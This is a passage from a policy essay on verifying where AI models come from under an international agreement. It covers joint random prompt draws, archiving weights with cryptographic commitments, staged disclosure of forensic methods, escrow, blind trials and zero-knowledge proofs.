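2. Each side publishes a commitment to its number, with its own name included so that the other side cannot simply copy it.
3. Once both commitments are public, the two sides reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number matches its commitment.
4. They combine the numbers as r = (r₁ + r₂) mod M, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by M, the number of possible values.
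5. The program uses r to select the prompts, and the examiners run the test.

Suppose M is 1,000, the inspectorate picks 417 and the rival picks 806. The sum is 1,223, so r is 223. If the inspectorate chose its number at random, every value of r from 0 to 999 was equally likely, whatever the rival chose. The same is true if the rival chose at random, so each side has to trust only its own random number. In practice, M must be enormous, because with only 1,000 possible numbers, either side could compute the commitment for each one and see which the other had picked.

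The side that reveals its number second learns the result first, so if it dislikes the prompts, it can still claim a technical fault and ask to start again. Suppose 5 percent of draws would let a disguised model pass. A rival who can force up to three new draws raises its chance of passing to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The agreement should therefore treat a side that fails to reveal its number as having refused the inspection.

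The draw reveals the prompts to the rival, but this does no harm in the current case, because the rival can no longer change the copies of B that other people have downloaded. The inspectorate can use its own secret prompts to look for suspicious models and hold a joint draw only when it needs to prove a match, so it never has to reveal the secret prompts in the dispute.

The collection of text must be very large, or an evader could practice on all of it before releasing a model. Tang and colleagues found that disguises made with 200 prompts did not work on 200 others, but their test doesn't show whether disguises made with a million prompts would. Text that people wrote after B's release would be even safer, since nobody could have practiced on it.

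Joint draws don't suit every method. Chang and colleagues' watermark test depends on a key that the teacher's developer must use before distillation, so the two sides can't draw it afterwards.

### When prompts wear out

A secret probe set becomes less reliable each time the inspectorate uses it. More staff may see the prompts, and if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record them. An evader can also learn from the verdict alone whether a disguise worked on that set, and can learn more from a published score.

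If each use has a chance *q* of exposing the prompts, the chance that they are still secret after *k* uses is:

(1 − q)^k

If each use has a 5 percent chance of exposing the prompts, they are more likely than not to be exposed after 14 uses. At 1 percent, that takes 69 uses. The inspectorate may never learn of the exposure, which is a good reason to replace the prompts every time.

Replacing the secret prompts takes fairly little computation for TrFP. The inspectorate has to measure its stored models again, because it can't compare fingerprints made with different prompts. An archive of 1,000 models and a set of 200 prompts would require 200,000 short runs, far less work than training even a small language model. But the inspectorate must keep the models, not just their old fingerprints. LLMPrint would take more work to refresh, because the examiner has to search for 300 suitable prompts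 for each original model.

The inspectorate should also try each new set of test inputs on models of known origin before it measures the suspect model. If it could discard a set after seeing the suspect's score, it could keep drawing new sets until it got the result it wanted.

Exposed prompts can still help detect evasion. An honest model should score about the same on an exposed set as on a fresh one from the same source, so a model that looks much less related on the old prompts than on the new ones has probably been disguised. In Tang and colleagues' test, the disguised models scored close to −1 on the prompts that the evader knew, while unrelated models in the main test averaged 0.248. A careful evader could avoid such an extreme score, but would still have to explain the gap between the two sets.

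### When announcing a random inspection costs nothing

An inspector can publish the rules for drawing test inputs and still keep the draw itself secret until the test. Game theorists have studied this distinction in inspection games, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes how an inspector can become the "leader" in such a game by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

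For example, in a small case of the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an agreement lasts for two periods and the inspector can inspect in only one of them. The other party wants to cheat once and can see whether an inspection has taken place. If the inspector inspects in the first period, the other party can safely cheat in the second.

Suppose that cheating undetected gains the cheat 1 point and costs the inspector 1. Getting caught costs the cheat 1 point and the inspector half a point, because even a detected violation means that the agreement has failed to prevent cheating. Let *p* be the chance of an inspection in the first period. A party that waits gains *p* on average, since it can cheat later only if the inspection comes first. A party that cheats immediately gains (1 − p) − p. The two are equal when:

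p = 1 − 2p, so p = 1/3

The inspector should use this chance whether or not it announces it. If it makes no announcement, the other party's equilibrium strategy is to cheat in the first period two times out of three. If the inspector commits publicly to *p* = 1/3, the other party does best to wait. It is strictly indifferent at exactly one third, but the inspector could settle the matter by raising the chance very slightly. The probabilities work out as follows:

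| Outcome | Without an announcement | With a binding announcement |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 22% | 67% |
| Violation detected | 22% | 0% |
| Violation undetected | 56% | 33% |

The inspector's average loss falls from 2/3 of a point to 1/3, although it inspects with the same probability in the first period. Von Stengel proves a similar result for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. The other party complies as long as the inspector has inspections left.

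This result depends on the inspector announcing only the odds of an inspection, not which period it will inspect. The inspector must also stick to those odds, even though it will be tempted not to inspect if it expects compliance. The other party must be able to check the odds. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel with verifiable probabilities and suggests that a treaty could include a public device for making random choices. The parties could also make the random draw jointly.

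More generally, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a player who can commit in this way does at least as well as in the equilibrium without commitment. The basic reason is that the player can always announce the odds it would have used anyway. A forensic inspectorate can therefore publish its rules for selecting prompts, or for choosing which models to examine, and keep only the result of the draw secret.

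That guarantee assumes that the opponent would have worked out the odds without the announcement. A real evader may guess wrongly. If it expects only questions about truthfulness, for example, publishing the full range of subjects will help it prepare. The guarantee also does not show that a fixed procedure is safe to publish. Most evaders who knew LLMPrint's procedure escaped it, and announcing the odds of a random draw would not fix that weakness.

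Von Stengel also assumes that an inspection always catches a violation and never raises a false alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allow for false alarms. They still assume that the inspector tells the other party about the procedures in advance, and find that under reasonable assumptions the other party complies.

An inspectorate that publishes its method should avoid promising to use only that method. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers cases in which the offender acts first and the enforcer chooses its response after seeing the offense. Earlier theorists had dismissed such cases because an offender could not credibly commit to breaking the rules, but a state that releases an open-weight model has made a visible choice that it cannot take back. The inspectorate can announce how it will draw its prompts and still reserve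 the right to examine the same weights later with a method not yet invented.

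## Publishing in stages, after the evidence is secured

A developer who has released an open-weight model can remove it from a website or issue a new version, but can't alter copies that other people have already downloaded. An inspectorate can therefore limit the damage from publishing its method by first saving a copy of every relevant model. Evaders can then use what they learn only on models they release later.

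The earlier break-even calculation gives an idea of what this is worth. Suppose again that the method detects 95 percent of violations while it is secret and 43 percent once it is public. If *f* is the share of all violations that involve models already in the archive, the average detection rate after publication is:

f × 0.95 + (1 − f) × 0.43

If *f* is 0.8, the average is 0.85, and acceptance has to rise only about 1.1-fold for publication to be worthwhile, compared with 2.2-fold without an archive. But *f* falls as developers release new models, and once it reaches 0.5, acceptance has to rise 1.4-fold. The archive gives the inspectorate time, which it should use to develop its next method.

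### Proving how old a file is

A rival may say that the inspectorate tampered with its copies. For model B, which anyone can download, the inspectorate can ask institutions in neutral states to save the same file on the day of release. This is harder for model A, which perhaps nobody else outside the rival state has. The inspectorate should publish a commitment to A on the day it obtains the file. If it does so before B's release, the rival can't plausibly say that an outsider, or the inspectorate itself, made A by downloading and fine-tuning B. The rival could still say that A is an early saved copy from B's own registered training run, and its training records might show whether that is true.

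If the inspectorate published a separate commitment for A, the rival could tell when the inspectorate had obtained something. To avoid this, the inspectorate can publish one code every day that covers everything in its archive. It calculates a code for each file, then repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. With 1,024 files, this takes ten rounds, and the inspectorate can later prove that A was among them by revealing A's code and ten others. If it adds a secret random number to each file before calculating the codes, those ten codes won't reveal what else is in the archive.

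Anthropic keeps a public ledger of commitments for the software flaws that its Claude models find. *About this dashboard* explains that each entry begins as a code and a date. When Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the code from the published file and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. However, Anthropic takes the dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or listed the code. A hostile state would not accept such dates, so an inspectorate should have institutions in several countries record each code on the day it appears.

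### Why the archive needs full weights

Fingerprints take up much less space than models. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, more than ten million times as much as its TrFP fingerprint. But a fingerprint contains only what one method measures, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

In the Pangu dispute, for example, HonestAGI used a fingerprint with only four numbers for each layer. If everyone had kept only those numbers and deleted the model, Wang and colleagues could not have examined the model with GhostSpec and compared their result with HonestAGI's.

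The inspectorate also needs the files required to run the model, including its configuration and the program that splits text into tokens. It should save the most precise version available, because some copies have rounded weights to take up less space. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the inspectorate can save its answers, but it can't put new questions to that version once the developer withdraws it.

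Saving everything would be expensive. If each of the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face held a model with 7 billion parameters, the archive would need about 41 petabytes. An inspectorate concerned with large training runs could save only models above a certain size and those from developers with enough chips for such a run. It should make the rule broad, because it can't know in advance which models will matter.

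### Retests of Olympic samples

Anti-doping laboratories store athletes' samples after the Olympic Games and retest some of them when better methods become available. According to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), retests of 2,727 samples from London exposed 73 violations. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. Most of the cases involved anabolic steroids, which the laboratories found with a test that did not exist in 2012. An athlete who heard about the new test after the Games could not change a sample already in storage.

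The 2008 Beijing Games had a similar program. According to *IOC*, German Sport University Cologne's summary of the results, testers ran 4,800 tests during the Games and later selected 1,053 samples for retesting, which had led to 65 disciplinary cases by August 2017. Some earlier retests, in 2009 for Beijing and 2015 for London, had led to sanctions against only six athletes (IOC, 2017).

The International Testing Agency chose which London samples to retest by sport, country and any findings from investigations. An inspectorate could examine its whole archive instead, because testing a model takes little computing. But if a method wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated models, testing 1,000 of them will produce about ten false matches, and each new method will add more. The inspectorate should therefore confirm any match with a different method before accusing anyone.

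Unlike stored urine, a file does not deteriorate as long as someone maintains the copies, but the time allowed for bringing a case may run out. Anti-doping authorities had eight years to bring cases from the 2012 London Games, and have ten for samples collected since 2015. An agreement on AI might set a similar limit, but a finding would lose much of its practical value sooner. The IOC can take back a medal, and retests kept 41 athletes out of the 2016 Games in Rio, but nobody can undo a training run. An old finding could still show that a state's declarations were false.

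### How long to wait

Software security researchers have more experience with choosing how long to delay publication. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers a deadline to fix each flaw before it publishes the details. Its researchers had previously let makers decide when to publish, and Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. Between February 2015 and July 2025, under a 90-day deadline with an optional 14-day extension, makers fixed 96.9 percent of 1,927 flaws in time.

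The delays are getting shorter. Since November 13, 2026, Project Zero has published details after 90 days whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI helps attackers find the same flaws themselves, so withholding details protects users less than it used to. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws the company reports in January 2027.

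Disclosing a software flaw is only partly comparable to disclosing a forensic method. A software maker can use the delay to fix the flaw, after which publication does much less harm. An inspectorate has no equivalent fix, because evaders will learn the method when the delay ends, however long it was. The delay does give the accused state time to reply, and the inspectorate time to archive more models and prepare another method. Silvanovich's argument still applies, because a long delay is of little use if evaders are likely to work out or steal the method anyway.

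Project Zero has also stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw is fixed, because its researchers often had to negotiate with vendors about what counted as a fix. An inspectorate would have the same trouble if it promised to publish "once the accused has cooperated", so it should set a date for every stage after it notifies the accused.

### A schedule for models A and B

The table applies these ideas to the dispute over models A and B. Its dates are only a starting point, since nobody has tested what delay works best for model forensics.

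| Stage | Trigger | What the accused can check | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the method | It passes tests on models of known origin | Later, that nobody changed it after seeing B's score | That a new method may exist |
| Archive the models | A developer releases a relevant model, or the inspectorate obtains one another way | Later, how old the files are and whether anyone altered them | That the inspectorate keeps copies |
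| Examine B | Neutral institutions confirm that they have the same file | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Notify the accused | B scores above the threshold, and a second team and a different method confirm the match | The allegation, against its own training records | That B did not escape detection |
| Release the principle and error rates | 30 days after notice | Whether the idea is sound and the claimed error rates are plausible | The general idea |
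| Release the code, settings, reference set and threshold | 90 days after notice | How the method performs on models of its own | Enough to practice against the method |
| Release the used inputs | 120 days after notice | B's exact fingerprint, and the match itself if it has access to A | Which inputs the inspectorate used, but not the fresh ones it will use next |

The commitment should cover the code, settings, reference set, threshold and test inputs. The inspectorate could still commit to many methods and reveal only the one that gives the answer it wants. If each of 20 methods had a 1 percent chance of a false match and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Anthropic never removes a code from its ledger, even when it withdraws the finding. An inspectorate should follow the same rule and reveal every method it tried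 on B, including any that found no match.

The notice should identify B, state the score and threshold, give the date of the commitment to A, and ask the accused to preserve its training records. The inspectorate doesn't have to hand over A. A guilty state might destroy its records, but taking B off the internet would achieve nothing. A government that knew nothing about the training run would have 30 days to investigate before the matter became public.

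Project Zero handles notice more openly. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product and the date when details are due, but nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw, as Willis (2025) describes. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a macOS flaw reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Willis argues that the existence of a flaw should no longer surprise or alarm anyone. An accusation of breaking a treaty would, and it might be wrong. The inspectorate could instead publish the date of the next release and a commitment to the notice, then name the accused on day 30.

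Releasing the principle two months before the code makes sense for a method like LLMPrint, which caught nearly all evaders who knew only the general idea but few who also knew the procedure. It makes less sense for Thakur and Khoury's method, which a competent programmer could rebuild from its formulas, so the inspectorate might as well release everything on day 30.

Evaders can also plan around fixed dates. A developer with a finished model might wait until day 90, disguise it using the published code, and release it on day 100. A company would lose some of its lead over competitors by waiting, but a patient state might not mind. The inspectorate should have another method ready by day 90 and add the new method's commitment to the ledger before publishing the old method's code.

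### Restricted access in DNA screening

Neutral experts may be able to see the code before the public does. Biosecurity researchers recently arranged something similar for a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for dangerous sequences. In 2023, a team led by Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, found that AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software failed to flag it.

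The researchers worked confidentially with the companies and others for ten months to improve the software, and published only after the improvements were in wide use, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of their paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). A rival state would likewise object to a forensic finding described too vaguely to reproduce.

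*Science* published the paper on October 2, 2025, after the researchers agreed to share the sensitive data and code through a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that require secrecy. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be. The arrangement also includes rules for lifting the restrictions when the risk subsides and for finding a new custodian if the nonprofit closes. Microsoft has provided an endowment to pay for the arrangement.

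The researchers also had to decide whom to tell before publication. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. By that standard, an inspectorate would lose little by showing its method to leading specialists in model forensics, who could probably rebuild it from its basic principle.

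With a similar system, experts from neutral states could test the code from day 30 instead of day 90. The system would help the accused state less, because the committee is meant to keep out people who might misuse the material, and that state's experts would be obvious candidates for exclusion. They should therefore get the code on the scheduled date without having to apply.

### When early recipients leak

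Each early recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If 20 experts each have an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the code, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

Microsoft runs a program that gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare defenses. In 2025 it notified them about a flaw in its SharePoint software on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and attacks began as early as July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought someone in the program had probably used the information to create the attacks. The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it.

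After investigating, Microsoft cut back the early notices it gives companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These companies would now get written descriptions but no working attack code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). An inspectorate could also give riskier recipients less detail. But experts appointed by a state will normally report to its government, whatever agreement they sign, so the inspectorate should assume that anything it shows them reaches that government.

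A leak can also disrupt the publication schedule. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that in October 2026, leaked details and a broken promise of secrecy forced the early release of a fix for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Under Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes its own details immediately if someone else makes them public. An inspectorate should likewise publish its code if it leaks, so that honest critics have it as well as evaders. If the inspectorate filled its archive before showing the code to outsiders, the leak would affect only later models.

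### Accusations that stay unproved for months

Under this schedule, the accused can't run the inspectorate's code until 90 days after the notice, and the accusation is public for the last 60 of those days. The accused will use that time to say there is no evidence. Giving neutral experts early access would help, because they could report whether the method works while keeping its details private. If they also had access to both models, they could confirm the match.

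Sometimes 90 days is too long, for example if the rival seems to be using A to train something more dangerous. Project Zero has a separate seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. An agreement could include a similar fast track, though it would leave the inspectorate less time to archive other models and prepare its next method.

The archive does not help inspectors detect models that stay on a secret server. It may even encourage developers to keep models there, since a state that expects inspectors to retest its releases for ten years has a reason to stop releasing weights. The state would lose some influence, because people elsewhere could no longer build on its models, but a state with something to hide might accept that loss. Staged publication does not solve this problem, so inspectors would have to look for the training run itself, for example by monitoring chips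 or talking to whistleblowers.

### Keeping to the dates

A government may want to postpone a release during trade talks, or because its intelligence service still finds the method useful. Releases can also be late without such motives. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, by Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, reports that about three weeks after Anthropic launched its ledger, ten findings were past its 90-day limit and still unrevealed, and another 168 would reach the limit within a month. Garrity also complained that Anthropic's many exceptions made it hard to tell when a release was due. But because the ledger was public, an outsider could at least notice the delay.

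An agreement can make release harder to postpone by making it automatic. The inspectorate could encrypt the code and settings before it sends the notice, publish the encrypted file, and divide the key among institutions in five countries so that any three can open the file on the due date. No single government could then block the release or bring it forward.

The agreement could still allow exceptions if the inspectorate has to announce each one with a reason and a new date. Project Zero keeps a public record of its exceptions, which lists only 10 extended deadlines out of 2,103. Some of the ten involved related flaws, so Project Zero counts five exceptions in 12 years. It also publishes early if the software's maker asks, but an inspectorate should not copy that rule, because an accused state that is evading the agreement could use it to get the code sooner.

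If the inspectorate discovers before day 90 that its accusation was wrong, it should say so publicly and still release the code on time. If it could quietly drop false accusations, its published error rates would be too low, and outsiders could not find the fault that caused the mistake.

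## Placing the method in escrow for closed inspection

Publishing in stages still gives evaders the code within months of an accusation. An inspectorate that wants to use its method for longer can put it in escrow. A third party, the custodian, holds a sealed copy, and agreed experts examine it in private. Other governments then rely on those experts rather than on the inspectorate's word alone.

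### How an escrow would work

An escrow has to stop the inspectorate from changing its method after seeing the result, and stop the experts from taking the method home. It could work like this:

1. The inspectorate puts everything needed to repeat a test into one file: code, settings, reference set, threshold and test inputs. It adds a record of every model it left out of the reference set, with the reason.
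2. It adds a long random number to the file and publishes a commitment. The commitment comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code, typically of 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guess against the code.
3. It encrypts the file, gives it to the custodian and divides the key among institutions in several countries.
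4. Only then does it examine model B.
5. If the accused disputes the finding, the key holders open the file in a guarded room with no network connection. The experts recalculate the commitment, then build the program from its source code, so that nobody can show them one program and run another.
6. The experts leave their notes and devices behind and take away only a report in an agreed form.

The form of the experts' report affects how much it can reveal about the method. A verdict of "match" or "no match" carries one bit of information, and a score with four decimal places carries about 13. A written description of a fault can reveal far more, but it is also the most useful thing the experts can produce. The custodian could remove details that would help evaders, but the inspectorate should have no power to suppress the finding.

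The agreement also has to say when the custodian opens the deposit to others. These triggers would cover the main cases:

| Event | What the custodian releases |
|---|---|
| Experts find a fault that could change a verdict | A description of the fault and its effects, to all parties |
| The inspectorate uses a version it never deposited | The history of versions, to all parties |
| The inspectorate blocks an inspection it agreed to | The whole method, to neutral experts |
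| The method leaks | The whole method, to everyone |
| The inspectorate retires the method, or the deposit reaches an age limit | The whole method, to everyone |

### A hidden change in New York's DNA software

Courts have more experience than arms controllers with secret forensic software. New York City's crime laboratory wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to estimate how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. Starting in 2011, the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the laboratory refused for more than five years to let defense experts review the program, even under a court order to keep it secret.

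In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the defense in a gun case the code for FST, its DNA comparison program, but barred the reviewers from discussing the code. The reviewers found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. FST compared DNA at 15 places on the genome. The function dropped a place from the calculation if the variants found there had a combined frequency of at least 97 percent in any of four reference populations, even if the dropped data would have helped the suspect.

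The laboratory had changed the program in 2011, soon after its launch, because of a problem with the math. It ran what it called a performance check, but did not repeat the full validation or tell the state commission that had approved FST. An official later said the laboratory had not needed to tell the commission because the change did not affect the method.

The judge lifted the secrecy order in 2017 and ProPublica published the code, so Matthews and colleagues could measure what the function did. They ran FST with and without the function on 439 mixtures that the laboratory had made from known people's DNA, and found that it dropped data from 104 of them. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to any of them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons.

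By the paper's counts, FST wrongly pointed to a non-contributor in 23 comparisons whether the function was on or off, though not the same 23. Turning the function on removed five false matches and created five new ones, four of them in comparisons that had correctly excluded the person. Counting false matches in that sample would not alone have revealed any difference, so an escrow must let somebody read the code.

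The paper found no evidence that the laboratory meant to harm defendants, and the laboratory still defended FST when the judge released the code. The closed review did uncover something the state commission didn't know about, but the secrecy order kept the details from other defendants until 2017.

Inspectors also need to run the code, not just read it. Reviewers of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program, were at first allowed only pen and paper but later won access to an electronic copy they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Reading FST's code revealed that the program dropped data, but it took thousands of runs to show how often this changed the answer.

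### The threshold that WADA could not defend

A sound test can also fail because of its threshold, as in the Court of Arbitration for Sport case *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*. Veerpalu, an Estonian skier, gave a blood sample in January 2011, which the laboratory tested for injected growth hormone. An injection contains only one form of the hormone, so the laboratory measured the ratio between different forms.

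Laboratories measure the ratio with two kits. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had set the thresholds for men at 1.81 and 1.68, and a positive test required ratios above the thresholds on both kits in both portions of the sample. Veerpalu's ratios in the second portion were 2.73 and 2.00. The ski federation banned him for three years, and he appealed.

The arbitrators accepted that the test was reliable, but not that its thresholds were. WADA said that only one clean sample in 10,000 would exceed them, but it had calculated them from the samples of 45 men for one kit and 48 for the other. If none of 48 clean men exceeds a threshold, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 6 percent of clean men would. WADA reached its figure of 0.01 percent by assuming that the ratios followed a particular statistical distribution.

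WADA used a different curve in its later checks, and its experts at first told the arbitrators the wrong one. It had also excluded some samples as suspicious without adequately explaining which ones or why. The arbitrators complained that only WADA and the federation knew exactly how WADA had calculated the thresholds. They also refused to consider Veerpalu's earlier test results, because the federation had not supplied the laboratory records. An inspectorate that hints at further secret evidence should expect arbitrators to refuse to consider it too.

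The arbitrators ruled for Veerpalu in 2013 but said the thresholds were not necessarily wrong. WADA then had two independent teams, in Montreal and Paris, analyze 21,943 samples. They recorded which samples they included and excluded, and their paper passed peer review. The threshold for men stayed at 1.81 on the first kit and rose to 1.87 on the second. That is still below the 2.00 in Veerpalu's case, so WADA's poor records may have hurt its case more than the figure did.

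Arbitrators accepted the new thresholds in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014). The study behind them still relied on an assumed statistical curve. It had 5,092 samples from men for the second kit, and without assuming a curve, that many clean samples could show only that fewer than about 6 in 10,000 exceed a threshold. But by then outsiders could see the teams' assumptions and dispute them.

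The arbitrators in Lallukka's case also said that their job was to judge whether the experts' conclusions followed soundly from the facts, not to repeat the experts' work. Governments that receive a report from an escrow inspection will be in much the same position, so the deposit should include both the threshold and how it was derived.

### Blind trials

A rival can measure how often a method is wrong without seeing it. In a blind trial, the rival supplies models whose origins it knows, labels them only with numbers, and publishes a commitment to the answer key. The inspectorate runs its secret method and hands in all its answers at once. The rival then reveals the key, and a neutral referee counts the mistakes.

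The rival should include difficult cases, such as unrelated models trained on the same data, which scored unusually high in the *TokenPrint* study. It should also use unpublished models, because the inspectorate could recognize a public model from its file without using the secret method.

Suppose the method wrongly matches unrelated models at a rate *p*. The chance of no false matches in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

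p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials this gives 2.95 percent. A handy approximation is 3/*n*.

| Trials without a false match | Upper limit on the false-match rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false match in 100 trials raises the limit on the false-match rate from 3 to 4.7 percent. The rival should count missed matches separately, using models that are related. If the method recognizes all 50 independent pairs of related models, the limit on its miss rate is 5.8 percent.

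A hundred trials can expose a bad method, but they are too few to justify an accusation. If one model in 100 hides a violation and the method detects 95 percent of violations, a false-match rate of 3 percent would produce about three false accusations for every correct one. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 trials, and the models must be independent, as in a reference set. The rival could train small models for these trials, but the results might not apply to large ones.

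The rival can also learn from trials how the method responds. If it receives a verdict on every model, it can include some disguised ones and see which go undetected. Seven yes-or-no answers can single out one of 128 possibilities, so a hundred verdicts could reveal a great deal.

The referee can limit what the rival learns by announcing only the total number of mistakes. For 100 trials, the total carries less than 7 bits of information, compared with up to 100 bits for the separate verdicts. But if the method makes no mistakes, the rival can work out every verdict from its own answer key. The referee should therefore collect models from several states and pick some at random, without saying which. The agreement should also limit the number of rounds.

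### Finding a computer that both sides trust

Inspectors have to run the method on somebody's computer. A machine supplied by the inspectorate could display scores that the code never produced, and one supplied by the rival could secretly record the method or the weights of model A.

Arms-control experts face the same problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector may want to use a radiation detector to confirm that an object is a warhead, but the full readings would reveal design secrets. The host must certify that the detector is safe and leaks no secrets, and the inspector must authenticate it by checking that it measures accurately. Each wants to be the last to handle the detector in private, in case the other has tampered with it.

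One partial solution is to build several identical machines. If the host tampers with one of ten, and the inspector takes apart five at random and uses one of the rest, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of finding the altered machine and a 10 percent chance of using it. This works only if the inspector can recognize tampering, which is very hard with modern chips.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design that does not require the two sides to agree on a chip. The working paper is about checking what rival states run in their data centers, but the design would also suit an escrow. Each side relies on its own computers, inside a sealed environment that releases only information in an agreed format. Both sides need to trust only simple analog components, which are easier to inspect than chips.

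In an escrow, the inspectorate's computer and the rival's would receive the same files and each calculate the score. The inspectorate could block any output from the rival's computer that differed from its own result, leaving little room to leak a secret in the answer. Different chips round numbers differently, so the results may still differ in the last few decimal places, and those digits could carry a hidden message. To prevent this, the two sides should use exact integer arithmetic or report only a few digits. The rival's computer must also stay in the room until the inspectorate has wiped its memory or destroyed it.

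A mismatch would not prove cheating. Cankaya notes that an attack, a software bug or a stray particle that flips a bit could cause one, and wants the parties to agree in advance on how to determine the cause. The design is a draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

States have accepted comparable risks before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors near sensitive sites. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. An escrow could likewise begin with an old method that the inspectorate could do without.

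### What a zero-knowledge proof can and cannot show

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted computer, because it lets one party show that it performed a calculation correctly on secret data without revealing the data. The prover first publishes a commitment to the data. It then turns each step of the calculation into equations and proves that they all hold, using checks that depend on random numbers it could not predict. A false result has only a negligible chance of passing.

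Suppose the inspectorate has published commitments to model A and to its test inputs. A proof could show that the agreed method gives a score of 0.91 when applied to those inputs, the committed weights of A and the public weights of B. The rival could check this without receiving A or the inputs. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a proof of this kind, in which a developer shows that it calculated a fingerprint correctly from private weights.

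Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle hide the method itself, but they are better suited to hiding model A than to hiding an untested method. A program that printed 0.91 for every pair of models would also produce a valid proof. The proof would not show that the method can tell related models from unrelated ones, that the reference set is fair, or that model A came from the rival.

Proving a run of a large model used to take a prohibitive amount of computation, but that amount has fallen quickly. zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. That still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running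 the model. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token, at around 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. It works on passages of 1,024 tokens, so at that speed 200 full-length prompts would take about 31 minutes per model. Proving a TrFP score would take longer, because the proof would also have to cover the fingerprint calculation, and nobody appears to have built that part yet.

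The inspectorate must also commit to the weights in a form that the proof system can use. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 34 to 39 hours. The inspectorate should make this commitment as soon as it obtains A, because linking the weights to an ordinary commitment later would require another large proof.

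Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that systems like FlashProve produce proofs about an integer-only version of the model, which is not exactly what a company runs for its customers. Sable's integer version of one model matched the original's most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. But an inspectorate does not need to prove what a company served, so the two sides could define the score using integer versions of both models and use blind trials to check that the score still separates related models from unrelated ones.

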